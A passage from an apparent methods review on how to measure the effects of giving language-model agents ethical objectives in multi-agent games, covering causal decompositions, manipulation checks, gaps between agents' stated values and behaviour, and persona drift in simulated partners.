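Claude Haiku 4.5 gave about twice as much alongside generous partners, while GPT-5.6 Luna gave about half as much. Luna's response makes sense for a player that cares about its own payoff, because five partners who each give 4 units reach the target without its help after six rounds. An altruistic focal agent's moves alone could therefore have a positive spillover effect in Hu and colleagues' game and a negative one in this game.

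### Hiding the label

*Why Are We Moral?* compares simulated hunter-gatherer groups in which agents can see one another's moral types with groups in which they must work them out from behaviour. Each run starts with eight GPT-5-mini agents, two of each type. Universal agents care about everyone, reciprocal agents about those who share their moral concern, kin-focused agents about their family, and selfish agents about themselves. The agents gather plants, hunt, share food, fight and have children, who inherit their parent's type.

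A type survives a run if at least one member is alive at step 80, so several types can survive the same run.

| Moral type | Runs survived with types visible (of 8) | Runs survived with types hidden (of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | 4 | 4 |
| Reciprocal | 2 | 2 |
| Kin-focused | 6 | 2 |
| Selfish | 2 | 0 |

The universal agents' survival rate rose from 50 percent when types were visible to 100 percent when they were hidden, but the difference is only suggestive, with a two-sided p-value of about 0.21 by Fisher's exact test. Universal agents died out in 4 of the 12 runs, all among the eight with visible types. If visibility made no difference, all 495 ways of distributing four failures among the 12 runs would be equally likely. In 70 of them, all four failures fall among the runs with visible types. The two-sided test also counts 33 combinations that lean the other way, because those splits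 are no more probable than the observed one, so the p-value is (70 + 33)/495. The differences for the other three types are weaker still, with p-values above 0.5.

The researchers attribute the pattern to a "cost of moral judgment". Universal agents help everyone, so they needn't identify others' types, and nobody is likely to mistake them for selfish. Reciprocal agents may wrongly exclude a potential ally. The case studies make this explanation plausible, but the survival counts provide little support for it. The researchers also cite runs in which agents had fewer chances to communicate. Universal agents survived in 2 of 4 of these runs, the same rate as in the baseline, and reciprocal agents survived in 3 of 4.

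Hiding every type at once also changes how agents treat non-altruists, such as how kin-focused agents treat selfish ones, and that could affect the altruists' survival too. To isolate the effect of the altruists' label, an experimenter could hide only that label or attach it to an agent of another type. Counting early gifts to the altruists and attacks on them would then measure other agents' response more directly than survival does.

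Agents' conduct can reveal their types even without labels. When the researchers had GPT-5 infer agents' types from their behaviour in the baseline runs, it was right 89 percent of the time. An attentive partner might also infer the focal agent's type after enough rounds and respond to it, even though the experimenter has not announced it.

A label can also change how partners interpret a message. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, asked eight models to rate moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale. They then attributed the same alternative rating to the model itself, to the user or to another AI. The models were generally more influenced by a rating when it was presented as their own earlier answer. A group experiment could similarly send partners the same message from "an altruist", "an egoist" or an unlabelled agent, so that any difference in the partners' contributions would come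 from the label.

To isolate the effect of the focal agent's messages, the experimenter could keep its moves and label the same but replace the messages with neutral ones of similar length. Switching off the chat would be a worse comparison because it would also stop the partners from talking to one another.

### Direct and mediated effects

Replacing the agent's moves while keeping its objective, or the reverse, makes it possible to measure each route. Let R(*x*, *m*) be the partners' total contribution when the focal agent has objective *x*, with any label and messages that come with it, and makes moves *m*. Let *x* be 1 for a utilitarian objective and 0 for none, and let *m*₁ and *m*₀ be the moves that the agent makes in each case. The whole spillover effect is R(1, *m*₁) − R(0, *m*₀), which splits into

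mediated effect = R(0, *m*₁) − R(0, *m*₀)

direct effect = R(1, *m*₁) − R(0, *m*₁).

The mediated effect occurs through the focal agent's moves, and the direct effect occurs through any other route. R(0, *m*₁) corresponds to the scripted copy, which makes the same moves as the utilitarian agent but lacks its objective, label and messages.

In the four-agent contribution game, suppose the partners give 6 units in total when the focal agent is a labelled utilitarian that contributes 10, but only 4 when it is an unlabelled script that also contributes 10. Suppose too that they give nothing when the focal agent gives nothing, with or without the label. The mediated effect is then 4 − 0 = 4 units, and the direct effect is 6 − 4 = 2 units.

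If the direct effect is measured with the focal agent's selfish moves instead, R(1, *m*₀) − R(0, *m*₀) is zero, because nobody rewards a self-declared utilitarian that keeps its money. The mediated effect then accounts for all 6 units. The label matters only when the conduct supports it, so a researcher should report all four values of R rather than a single percentage for each route.

These comparisons are straightforward in a one-round game. In a repeated game, the focal agent's recorded moves may not fit what the new partners do. Changing only the last round avoids this problem because nobody can respond afterwards. Huynh and colleagues recalculated the results of 323 games in which Qwen3-235B played with another model and the group missed its target. They changed each of Qwen's final-round payments of 0 to 2 and left all other moves as recorded. With that change, the group would have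 reached its target in 92 percent of those games. The missing payments were therefore decisive in most of these failures, but the calculation doesn't explain why Qwen withheld them.

### Effects that travel through chosen agents

In *Agent-Specific Effects*, Triantafyllou and colleagues avoid the drawbacks of freezing an agent's later moves by comparing three versions of the same run. In the first, they change one agent's action and let everyone respond. In the second, they leave the action unchanged. In the third, they also leave it unchanged, but make a chosen set of agents repeat their actions from the first version and all other agents repeat theirs from the second. The difference in outcome between the third and second versions is the effect that passes through the chosen agents.

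A game with two agents illustrates the calculation. A and B take turns contributing. After the first turn, each gives half of what the other has just given. The changed action is A's first contribution, which is 8 units instead of 0.

| Turn | First version: A opens with 8 | Second version: A opens with 0 | Third version: A's moves from the second, B's from the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (A) | 8 | 0 | 0 |
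| 2 (B) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 (A) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 (B) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 15 | 0 | 5 |

A's opening gift raises the total by 15 units, 5 of them through B's behaviour. The older method, the path-specific effect, would show B the opening gift but hold A's third-turn move at 0. B would then give 4 units on turn 2 and nothing on turn 4, so the method would attribute only 4 units to B. It would miss the unit that B gives on turn 4 in response to A's reply to B's first gift.

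The same comparison works for an objective. The first version gives A a utilitarian objective and the second gives it none. The third combines A's moves from the second with the partners' moves from the first. In the contribution game, the researcher can add up the contributions. In a simulation like the fishery, where each catch changes how many fish remain, the researcher has to rerun the simulation with the combined catches. Some of those catches may be impossible because too few fish remain.

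Some of the differences between two versions may also come from luck, so the method has to keep each agent's luck the same. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that data about what agents do in each situation can't generally determine what the same luck would have produced in another situation. They therefore add an assumption called noise monotonicity, which requires that the possible actions can be ranked so that, in any given situation, a higher random draw never leads to a lower-ranked action. Roughly, if B was unusually generous for its situation in the recorded run, it stays unusually generous for its situation in the altered one. In their tests, using the wrong ranking could make the estimates considerably worse.

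Experimenters can often repeat a simulation's random events exactly, but this is harder with language models. Backmann and colleagues set the models' sampling randomness to zero where they could and still report some variation, which they trace to outside providers and the way the models' calculations run. Averaging many runs of each version reduces the problem, but the result then describes a typical group rather than what would have happened in one particular run.

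The method's main test used the sepsis simulation, with a clinician who could override the AI assistant's recommendations. The researchers looked at failed treatments and selected changes to a single action that would have raised the chance of success by at least 80 percentage points. In runs where the clinician trusted the assistant fairly strongly, the effect through the clinician alone exceeded 75 points for nearly 40 percent of the changes to the assistant's recommendations.

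With several partners, a researcher may also want to know which ones carried the influence. In their later work, Triantafyllou and colleagues use the Shapley value to divide the agents' share of an effect among them. This rule averages what each agent adds over every order in which the agents could join. Suppose 4 units travel through partner B alone, 6 through partner C alone, and 14 through both together, because their joint contributions earn a bonus. B adds 4 if it joins first and 8 if it joins second, so its share is the average, 6. C adds 6 if it joins first and 10 if it joins second, so its share is 8.

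## Checking that the agent took up its objective

Researchers can divide an effect among routes or partners only if there is one. If the group behaves the same way with and without the objective, the objective may make no difference in this game, or the focal agent may never have taken it up. A manipulation check helps distinguish these explanations.

In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) placed hundreds of language-model agents on a network, where each played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with its neighbours. In some versions, the prompts also included a backstory, such as being a student or having a particular gender. The backstories made no notable difference to the results. The agents may have ignored them, but they may also have adopted them fully, since being a student doesn't favour either cooperation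 or defection.

*The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) suggests that agents often fail to adopt the values their prompts assign. Its agents received value profiles from the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes, and discussed 15 topics such as labour and technology. In nearly half of cases, they did not show their assigned values at the outset. The paper calls this a failure of instantiation, and distinguishes it from a failure of retention, in which an agent loses values it showed at first.

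If some agents don't take up their objective, the measured effect shrinks. Suppose an objective makes an agent contribute 10 more units, but only if the agent takes it up. If half the agents do, the treatment and control arms differ by 5 units on average. Without a check, the experimenter would report that the objective has a weak effect, when the prompt had failed to get agents to adopt it reliably.

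### Questionnaires

The simplest check is to ask the agent about its values. Zhang and colleagues tested their prompts outside the simulated town with the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which has 57 questions and scores each value from 1 to 6. GPT-4o gave the following average scores.

| Value | No value prompt | Value emphasised | Value removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 5.48 | 5.93 | 1.21 |
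| Conformity | 4.82 | 5.97 | 1.14 |
| Tradition | 3.69 | 5.89 | 1.11 |
| Power | 3.19 | 5.97 | 1.11 |

The researchers divide each shift by the width of the scale and report an average of 0.48, which means GPT-4o's answers moved almost as far as they could. A single shift can be as large as 1, but the average can't exceed 0.5 because a value's upward and downward shifts start from the same point and together can cover the scale only once.

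Even so, agents may pass this check without acting on their objective. The conformity prompts moved the score about as far as the benevolence prompts did, but had almost no effect on the town's population. Conformity may not affect survival there, or the residents may have professed it without acting on it, and we can't determine which from the questionnaire.

An agent can get a perfect score on a questionnaire by echoing its prompt. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) prompted a chat version of GPT-5 to be extroverted or introverted, and collected ten sets of answers from each version. On a five-point extroversion scale, the extroverted version scored 5.00 every time and the introverted version averaged 1.27. But the prompts contained keywords from the same questionnaire, so the model could find the right answers by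 matching the questions to its instructions, without taking on the personality.

The benevolence prompt in Zhang and colleagues' study has a similar problem, because it states that the agent cares about the welfare of those close to it, which is much of what a benevolence question measures. If the agents had taken up the values more deeply, related values should have moved as well. The researchers checked this against Schwartz's theory, and only about half of the related values moved in the predicted direction. They call this consistency high, but it is roughly what chance would produce.

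Different questionnaires can rank a model's baseline values differently. With no value prompt, Mistral Medium 3 scored higher on benevolence than on power in the Portrait Values Questionnaire (5.0 versus 3.6 out of 6), but higher on power than on benevolence in ValueBench (8.8 versus 5.1 out of 10).

Questionnaires are still useful for finding prompts that don't work at all. In *Value-Based Large Language Model Agent Simulation for Mutual Evaluation of Trust*, Sakamoto, Uchida and Ishiguro (2025) varied how a prompt assigned one of Schwartz's ten values and scored how well the model's answers matched that value. In Japanese, Gemini scored 0.70 when the prompt addressed it in the second person and defined the value, but 0.34 when the prompt used the third person and gave no definition. In English, its scores ranged only from 0.71 to 0.82. GPT mostly scored slightly higher with the third person.

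An experimenter who uses ten paraphrases should therefore check all ten, in every language the experiment uses. All three model families in Sakamoto and colleagues' study scored lower in Japanese. Weaker uptake could be one reason Fukui's ethical text lowered the pathology index in English but not in Japanese, although Fukui used a different model.

### Professed and enacted values

*The Personality Illusion* (2025) provides the most relevant evidence on whether agents' answers predict their conduct, because it assigned personas to agents and then measured both. A statistical model could use an agent's questionnaire answers to reliably detect a persona that made it more agreeable or more self-controlled, but it mostly couldn't detect the persona from the agent's behaviour in separate tasks.

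*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) found a similar gap in models without assigned personas. Its 300 questions covered habits specific to language models, such as adding disclaimers nobody asked for, which addressed the objection that earlier gaps came from using questionnaires designed for people. The models' descriptions of themselves still had an average correlation of only 0.09 with human ratings of their behaviour. Verbosity was a partial exception, at 0.40.

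*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) reports that questionnaire scores predicted behaviour poorly across 25 models, even when the researchers built the test scenarios from the questionnaire's own statements. In *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026), questionnaire scores and behaviour differed by 22.7 percentage points on average.

These three studies compare different models, or a model's answers with its conduct. They don't compare prompts, so a questionnaire that ranks models badly might still detect a prompt's effect on a model. But their results make it unsafe to treat a benevolence score of 5.93 as evidence of benevolent conduct.

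A gap between an agent's stated values and its choices doesn't prove that it lacks those values. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found that answers to value questionnaires only modestly matched choices in scenarios, for both people and models.

An agent may also fail to act on an objective because it can't work out how. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls the general problem a "knowing-doing gap". In one game it cites, two players prefer different outcomes but both lose if they fail to coordinate. GPT-4 could explain that the players should take turns, but didn't do so when it played. Similarly, a utilitarian agent that contributes to a shrinking pot might be trying to maximise the group's total but miscalculating it. Asking the agent to calculate that total for each possible move would help to distinguish a miscalculation from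 a failure to take up the objective.

### Giving the agent separate decisions

A behavioural check has the agent make choices outside the main game and compares them with the choices each objective predicts. The rival objectives must predict different choices, as they do in the modified Prisoner's Dilemma. In the table below, the agent divides points between itself and a stranger, with its own points listed first. The generous objective is to give the stranger as much as possible.

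| Option A | Option B | Selfish | Utilitarian | Equality | Generous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 2 | 5 and 5 | A | B | B | B |
| 5 and 5 | 3 and 9 | A | B | A | B |
| 7 and 3 | 3 and 4 | A | A | B | B |

Each of the four objectives produces a different pattern of choices, so three decisions are enough to tell them apart if the agent chooses consistently. An agent that chooses at random matches any given pattern one time in eight, so the experimenter should repeat the three decisions with different amounts. The order of the options should also vary, because otherwise an agent that always picks the second option will look generous.

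The decisions used for this check should also resemble those in the main game. In *Your LLM, Your Style*, a model's behaviour was very stable within one register (a style of language suited to a setting), with a correlation of 0.93 between two halves of the same test. Across registers, the average correlation was 0.76, and the lowest was 0.37. An agent might therefore act as a utilitarian when dividing points in a formal exercise but as an egoist when fishing in a story about a village.

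The group's outcome isn't enough to show that agents took up their objective, because agents that follow quite different rules can produce similar group totals. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues compared their agents with people who had played the same network game. With Llama 4, cooperation fell early and then levelled off, as it had among the people, but the agents responded differently to their neighbours' moves.

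An agent's self-reports are easier to compare with its decisions if both use the same unit. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) includes a question that begins "Out of 100 situations like this, in how many would you" and ends with an action. If an agent answers that it would share in 90 but shares in only 40 of 100, the gap is 50 percentage points.

### Reading the agent's reasoning

Many language-model agents write out their reasoning before they move. This reasoning can reveal problems that a score would not, such as the agent misreading the payoffs, never mentioning its objective, or refusing to play the role.

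If an agent cites its objective in its reasoning, that is better evidence that it took up the objective than that the objective caused its choice. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) compares the values that models state with the dialogue they write in 4,941 scenarios. It found a mismatch that persisted when the models reasoned explicitly first. Correcting the finished dialogue improved the match more reliably than intervening in the reasoning, which suggests that the reasoning has limited control over the dialogue that follows.

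Training can make an agent's vocabulary a worse check on whether it took up its objective. An and Du (2026), in *MoralReason*, trained a small language model to make the choices that a given moral theory recommends. The model earned 3 points for a choice that fitted the theory and lost 1 for a choice that didn't, but it could also earn up to 2 points for using the theory's vocabulary in its reasoning. A wrong choice could therefore still score 1 point. The right choice always scored more, so the reward never favoured the wrong one. But the vocabulary would be useless as a check, because training rewarded it separately from the choice.

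An experimenter can test whether written reasoning affects an agent's choice by replacing the utilitarian agent's reasoning with reasoning that an agent wrote in the selfish arm. If the utilitarian agent still makes the same choice, the written reasoning probably didn't determine it.

Some researchers have another model read the transcripts. Eder and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify 50 simulated conversations, and it identified the assigned personality in 47 and the assigned opinion in all 50. This is better than a questionnaire because it examines what the agent did in conversation. But the prompt also specified the agent's linguistic habits, so GPT-5 may have recognised those.

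Judge models can also agree with an agent's self-description more than people do, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. On responsiveness, one of Contreras's five scales, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the judge models' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. Having people rate a sample of transcripts would guard against this.

### When to check

Asking an agent about its values before play can change how it plays. The question stays in its context for the rest of the run, and may remind a utilitarian agent of its objective or suggest one to an agent that had none. Suggesting an objective to the second agent makes the experimental arms more alike, so the measured effect of the objective is smaller.

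Asking agents about their objectives after the game avoids influencing their play, but their answers may be affected by what happened in the game. For example, a utilitarian agent whose partners exploited it for ten rounds might describe itself as selfish, and the experimenter could wrongly conclude that it never took up the objective.

Experimenters can avoid both problems with a language-model agent by copying it. Between moves, a simple agent consists of the model, the prompt and the conversation so far. The experimenter duplicates these, questions the copy and discards it, while the original continues without seeing the question. Questioning copies made before the first round and after rounds five and ten would show whether the agent never had the objective or lost it later. If the agent keeps notes outside the conversation, the copy needs those too.

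The experimenter can give the copies the point-division choices as well as questions. Testing twenty copies of one agent measures that agent at that moment more precisely, but the copies still count as one observation. With a Q-learning agent, the experimenter can read its table of estimates.

Human experiments lack this option, which matters for a dispute in psychology about whether manipulation checks are necessary. *Are manipulation checks necessary?* (Hauser, Ellsworth and Gonzalez, 2018) addresses the question, and *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) cites it in its work on language models that simulate users. One objection to the checks is that asking a question can itself act as a treatment. Another is that a randomised experiment can show, without a check, that a text changed an outcome.

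The reply to the second objection is that researchers usually want to make a claim about the objective, not just the text, and need some way to interpret a null result. For language-model agents, questioning a copy largely removes the first objection, because the agent that plays never sees the question. It doesn't prevent echoing, since a copy can repeat its prompt as easily as the original can.

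Researchers should also report how long an agent's values lasted. *ODD+LLM* (2026), a reporting checklist for simulations with language-model agents, has one item on whether an agent's identity is static or drifting and another on stability over time.

### When there is little room to move

A check can also fail because the agent already had the value. In Zhang and colleagues' questionnaire, emphasising benevolence could raise GPT-4o's score by at most 0.52 points, whereas removing it lowered the score by 4.27. If emphasising benevolence had no effect on a group, that would be very weak evidence about whether benevolence matters.

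An and Du tested Qwen3-4B-Base, a 2025 model, on 50 new dilemmas where utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics didn't all recommend the same action. The prompts mentioned no moral theory, so the model couldn't simply repeat one back. Its scores for the three theories add up to 1. Before it was trained towards any of them, it scored 0.586 for virtue ethics and 0.207 for each of the others. Utilitarian training raised the utilitarian score to 0.964, and deontological training raised the deontological score to 0.657. Training towards virtue ethics never improved on the starting score, which An and Du similarly attribute to the model's existing lean towards it.

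A ceiling effect does not fully explain the virtue result. A score of 0.586 is well short of 1, and the virtue score fell during training, whereas a model at its ceiling would have stayed level. Unstable training may be part of the reason, since the deontological score also declined after peaking halfway through. The published figures are the best scores reached during training, on the same 50 dilemmas, so they probably overstate the two successes as well.

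The scoring may also cap scores below 1. Each dilemma has two possible actions, so when the three theories disagree, two of them normally recommend the same action. A model that followed virtue ethics perfectly would therefore often agree with another theory too, which would reduce its virtue score. Calculating the score of a perfect follower of each theory before training would show how much room there is for improvement.

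### Checking the partners

The same checks are worth running on copies of the partners. Before the partners meet the focal agent, their answers and decisions should differ between arms only by chance. A larger difference would point to a fault in the experiment, such as the focal agent's prompt reaching the wrong agent. A difference that first appears after they meet is evidence that the focal agent has influenced them.

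It also helps to ask the copies what the focal agent did last round and what it seems to want. If they can't say, a spillover effect of zero may only mean that they didn't notice anything unusual.

Conversation can override a partner's values. *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?* (2025) uses short surveys to find each agent's view on a topic and its openness to other views, then observes pairs of agents in conversation. Agents with opposed views and little openness should disagree, but they may agree anyway. A partner's agreement with a utilitarian agent is therefore weak evidence that the partner was persuaded. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026), a simulation of social networks, sets a good standard by describing all its agents' profiles as "validated rather than asserted".

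### Reading the check and the outcome together

The experimenter should decide beforehand what counts as passing the check, and should keep runs that fail it in the main comparison. Dropping them would leave only agents that responded to the prompt in the objective arm, while the no-objective arm would still include agents that would not have responded to it.

| Check | Group outcome | Most likely readings |
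|---|---|---|
| Passed | Changed | The objective probably contributed, though the text may have changed other things too |
| Passed | Unchanged | The objective doesn't matter in this game, the partners offset it, there was no room for change, or there were too few runs to see an effect |
| Failed | Changed | The text worked by another route, such as its tone or a visible label, or the check missed a real change |
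| Failed | Unchanged | The experiment hasn't tested the objective, and the prompt or training needs work |

How to interpret a result depends on which check the agent passed. Based on the questionnaire, the conformity prompts in Zhang and colleagues' town belong in the second row. If copies of the residents made the same decisions with either prompt, the result would move to the last row, and we still wouldn't know whether conformity matters.

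## What else changes when the objective changes

An agent that passes a manipulation check has probably taken up its objective, but the sentence that stated the objective may have changed the agent in other ways. An agent told to want the greatest benefit for everyone might also become more cautious, write longer and warmer messages, spend more effort on each move, or guess that the experiment is about ethics. Any of these could change what the group does. The neutral-text and paraphrase arms don't rule out these side effects, because every good paraphrase of the objective may have the same ones.

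The effect of an agent's attitude to risk depends on the game. In Huynh and colleagues' game, a catastrophe may destroy everyone's money if the pool ends below its target, so a risk-averse agent has a reason to contribute even if it is selfish. In the Stag Hunt, cooperating earns 5 or 1 depending on what the partner does, and defecting earns 4 or 2, so a risk-averse agent would tend to defect. In a single round of the contribution game, risk aversion makes no difference, because a selfish agent does best by keeping everything whatever the others do.

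### Evidence that values bring side effects

Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024), in *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, fine-tuned Mistral 7B on examples of harmless, helpful and honest behaviour. The original model mostly described itself as neutral towards risk. The model trained on all three kinds of example called itself risk-averse in 98 percent of its answers. It also put less of a hypothetical sum into a risky investment, and telling it to enjoy risk didn't easily reverse the change. Fine-tuning is a stronger treatment than a sentence in a prompt, and Mistral 7B is an old, small model, so the result makes it plausible that an ethical prompt could also change an agent's attitude to risk, but doesn't show that it would.

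Prompts can also increase generosity without stating an ethical objective. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) used dictator games, in which one player divides a sum and the other has no say. Short default prompts had little effect on the division, but more elaborate ones, such as those from DeepSeek and Grok, made several models significantly more generous. A neutral text should therefore be as long and as elaborate as the ethical text.

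Prompts that emphasise different values may also change a model's internal activity in much the same way. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) recorded how Llama 3.1 8B's internal activity changed when prompts asked it to emphasise one of four values, including social justice and duties to future generations, in its answers about climate change. The changes for different values had similarities of about 0.70 to 0.85, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical.

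Much of a value prompt's effect inside this model is therefore shared by all four values. If ethical objectives behave similarly, and a utilitarian agent is compared with one that has no objective, the measured effect of utilitarianism would include this shared effect. Comparing the utilitarian agent with one that has a different ethical objective would remove most of the shared effect, but would no longer measure the effect of having an ethical objective.

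### How a treatment can change a simulated person

The fullest account of these side effects comes from research that uses language models to simulate people. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2025) had GPT-4o mini play a shopper and varied the prices of 40 grocery products from zero to twice the normal price. In an experiment on real shoppers, a randomly chosen price is unrelated to everything else about the shop and the customer. In the simulation, a higher price also raised the model's answers about the price it paid last time, the price of a competing product, and the number of days before the product expired.

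The simulated shoppers also responded implausibly to price. In a survey of about 1,000 real people, fewer were willing to buy as the price rose, but the simulated shoppers' willingness first rose and then fell.

Gui and Toubia trace the problem to an ambiguous prompt. The model learned from text in which a high price often goes with an expensive shop, where competing products cost more too. "The product is priced at $5" can therefore mean that somebody set the price to $5, or that the shopper is in the kind of place where the price happens to be $5. Shoppers behave differently in the two cases, so no model can predict both correctly from the same prompt.

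The sentence "You are a utilitarian" could give the agent one goal and change nothing else, or it could lead the model to play the sort of character that writers describe as utilitarian, who might be unsentimental, well read and comfortable with risk.

Stating more of the context might help, but it can also distort the decision. Describing the shopper's age, income and so on made the simulation more realistic but didn't fix it. When the researchers also stated a competing product's price, simulated customers bought Coca-Cola only if it cost no more than the competitor, a much stricter rule than real shoppers follow. In another test, as the researchers increased the number of stated characteristics from 14 to 30, the simulation's errors shrank and then grew, perhaps because the model gave too much weight to details that real people would ignore.

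Gui and Toubia's preferred remedy is to tell the model that the researchers chose the price at random. This made predictions more accurate for every GPT model they tested, by between 1 percent and more than 60 percent. But the new prompt also changed the model's role, from "a customer" to an expert in predicting customers' behaviour. So the comparison can't separate the effect of explaining the experiment from the effect of the new role.

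### Separating the effect from the change of character

Lin and colleagues developed this argument into a general account of "user drift", the change of character seen in the health coach's simulated client. A real person's traits exist before the treatment, but a language model simulating a person infers any unstated traits after reading the treatment, so the treatment can affect them.

Suppose a language model plays a human partner in the contribution game, and the prompt doesn't specify whether this person is trusting or wary. A trusting person would give 8 units alongside a utilitarian agent and 5 alongside an agent with no objective. A wary person would give 3 and 2, respectively. The model plays a trusting person in 80 percent of runs with the utilitarian agent, but in 40 percent of runs with the other agent.

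Let μ(*a*, *b*) be the average contribution when the partner meets agent *a* but has the mix of traits that the model infers when it meets agent *b*. Agent 1 is the utilitarian agent, and agent 0 is the agent with no objective.

| Agent the partner meets | 80 percent trusting | 40 percent trusting |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | μ(1, 1) = 7.0 | μ(1, 0) = 5.0 |
| No objective | μ(0, 1) = 4.4 | μ(0, 0) = 3.2 |

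The experiment compares 7.0 with 3.2 and reports an effect of 3.8 units. But part of that gap exists because the runs with the utilitarian agent contain more trusting people. This selection bias is 7.0 − 5.0 = 2.0 in the top row and 4.4 − 3.2 = 1.2 in the bottom row, an average of 1.6. Lin and colleagues show that, in general,

true effect = observed effect − average selection bias.

The true effect here is 3.8 − 1.6 = 2.2 units. In symbols,

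τ = [μ(1, 1) − μ(0, 0)] − ½{[μ(1, 1) − μ(1, 0)] + [μ(0, 1) − μ(0, 0)]}.

The bias can also be negative and hide a real effect. An experimenter can't calculate the bias directly, because μ(1, 0) and μ(0, 1) describe combinations that never occur in the experiment.

### Detecting and reducing drift

Lin and colleagues instead look for signs of drift with negative controls, measurements that the treatment should leave unchanged. A good negative control depends on the traits that might drift, but the treatment could not affect it in a real experiment. A person's race, for example, meets the second condition because no conversation can change it.

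They compare the answers in the two arms using the total variation distance:

TVD = ½ Σ |P(answer in arm 1) − P(answer in arm 0)|.

Suppose simulated partners describe their politics as follows.

| Answer | With the utilitarian agent | With no objective | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 10% | 20% | 10 points |
| Moderate | 40% | 50% | 10 points |
| Liberal | 50% | 30% | 20 points |

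The TVD is half of 10 + 10 + 20, or 20 percentage points (0.20). One answer in five would have to change to make the two arms match. A TVD of 0 means the arms are identical, and 1 means they have no answers in common.

Chance alone makes the measured TVD greater than zero, as Lin and colleagues point out. If a simulated person is equally likely to answer yes or no in both arms, 30 answers per arm will give an average TVD of about 0.10, and 5 answers will give about 0.25. The study used 30 trials per simulated person for most models but only 5 for Gemini 3 Flash, whose TVD would therefore look larger even if it drifted no more than the others. Randomly shuffling the arm labels and recalculating the TVD would show how large a value to expect by chance.

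When the TVD is too high, the researchers adjust the simulated person's description:

1. They ask the simulated person in both arms about further traits, such as religion or trust in the government.
2. They pool the answers from both arms, pick one set at random, and add it to the description in both arms.
3. They restart the experiment without the earlier conversation and measure the TVD again.
4. They repeat these steps until the TVD falls below a chosen threshold or they reach a limit on the number of rounds.

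The study tested six models, including Gemma 4 31B and Gemini 3 Flash, in two kinds of experiment. In one, a survey, simulated people read a statement for or against making border security a priority, then gave their own view. In the other, simulated people rated how likely they were to read a book or watch a film after a recommender praised or criticised it. Before adjustment, the arms differed substantially in most cases, although two of the smaller, older models showed very little drift in the film experiment.

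Adjustment steadily reduced the TVD in the survey, but results were mixed in the conversations, where GPT-OSS-20B barely improved. Adjusting for some of the usual demographics, such as income and education, initially made the survey arms less alike for several models. Adjusting for questions related to the treatment and the outcome helped more.

The estimated treatment effects also changed over the first few rounds and then settled. Lin and colleagues take this as evidence that drift had biased the original estimates. Gui and Toubia's results suggest another explanation, that stating more traits changed how simulated people made the decision. A falling TVD is also partly ambiguous, because a detailed description can make answers more predictable and so reduce chance differences between arms. Chance alone produces an average TVD of only about 0.04 when each arm has 30 answers and a 95 percent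 chance of yes.

Some of the survey's negative controls may not be valid either. One control asked how urgently the government should deal with terrorism, and a statement about border security could change a real person's view of that.

Adjustment also takes a lot of compute. The reported runs used about 3,000 GPU-hours in total. Each added trait lengthens the prompt and risks narrowing the population, so the estimate would apply to fewer kinds of people.

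### When the change of character belongs in the effect

Drift in the partners is a bias only if the partners stand in for people. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit of simulations with language-model agents, similarly distinguishes experiments about AI systems from experiments that use them as substitutes for people. In the example with trusting and wary partners, the right answer is 2.2 units if the partners represent humans and 3.8 units if they are the AI systems a company will deploy.

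Some changes in a simulated human are legitimate responses to an agent's behaviour rather than errors. For example, a real person might also come to trust that particular agent. Negative controls should therefore measure traits that the person had before the game, not trust in the other players.

When the partners are the deployed systems, adding fixed traits to their prompts would remove part of the real effect and test a different system from the one in use.

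But the figure of 3.8 units applies to a deployed system only if its agents would draw the same inferences as the partners in the experiment. A partner may become more trusting because the prompt describes four players in an economics game, a cue that a deployed purchasing agent would never see. The experiment should therefore use the deployed system's prompts and setting as far as possible. Even if the full 3.8 units are real, some of the contributions may have come from a change in the partners' character that any friendly message would have caused, rather than from partners rewarding generosity.

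Adding an ethical objective to the focal agent's prompt can also make the agent more cautious or its messages longer. A company deciding whether to add the sentence should count these effects along with its other consequences. A researcher who claims that the utilitarian objective raised the group's payoff has to rule them out as explanations, whether the partners represent people or AI systems.

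### Stating that an attribute is irrelevant

*Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* tests whether mentioning an attribute in the prompt stops it from changing. In one part of the study, the prompt described a user who liked either high or low risk, and the model chose a bright orange or dull grey phone case for them. Changing only the user's attitude to risk changed the model's choice of colour.

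The researchers tried two prompts to stop this. One gave the user a definite colour preference, and the other stated that the user had none. They tested five open-weight models on 477 artificial decision problems, or "worlds", that they hadn't used to develop the prompts. Some worlds involved risk and colour, and others involved patience and sound. They counted an unwanted shift when the total variation distance between choices for the two versions of the user exceeded 0.15.

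Depending on the model, 0 to 3.6 percent of worlds showed an unwanted shift with a definite preference, compared with 37.7 to 76.3 percent with a stated lack of preference. To pass, users without a preference only had to keep their choices the same when the attitude to risk changed. They didn't have to choose each colour half the time.

A definite preference works mainly by dominating the decision. A user who strongly prefers dull colours will choose grey whatever their attitude to risk, so changing that attitude can do little to shift the choice. A definite preference can also weaken the treatment. With one kind of definite preference, the effect of the risk description on Qwen3-32B's risk decisions fell to 82 percent of its original size.

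Failing to hold an attribute constant can change an experiment's main result. In 60 investment problems, the models chose between a volatile fund and a stable one for users who had no colour preference. A high-risk description, compared with a low-risk one, increased the choice of the volatile fund by 95.0 percentage points when that fund had a bright brochure and the stable one had a dull brochure. When the colours were swapped, the increase was 69.5 points, a difference of 25.5 points.

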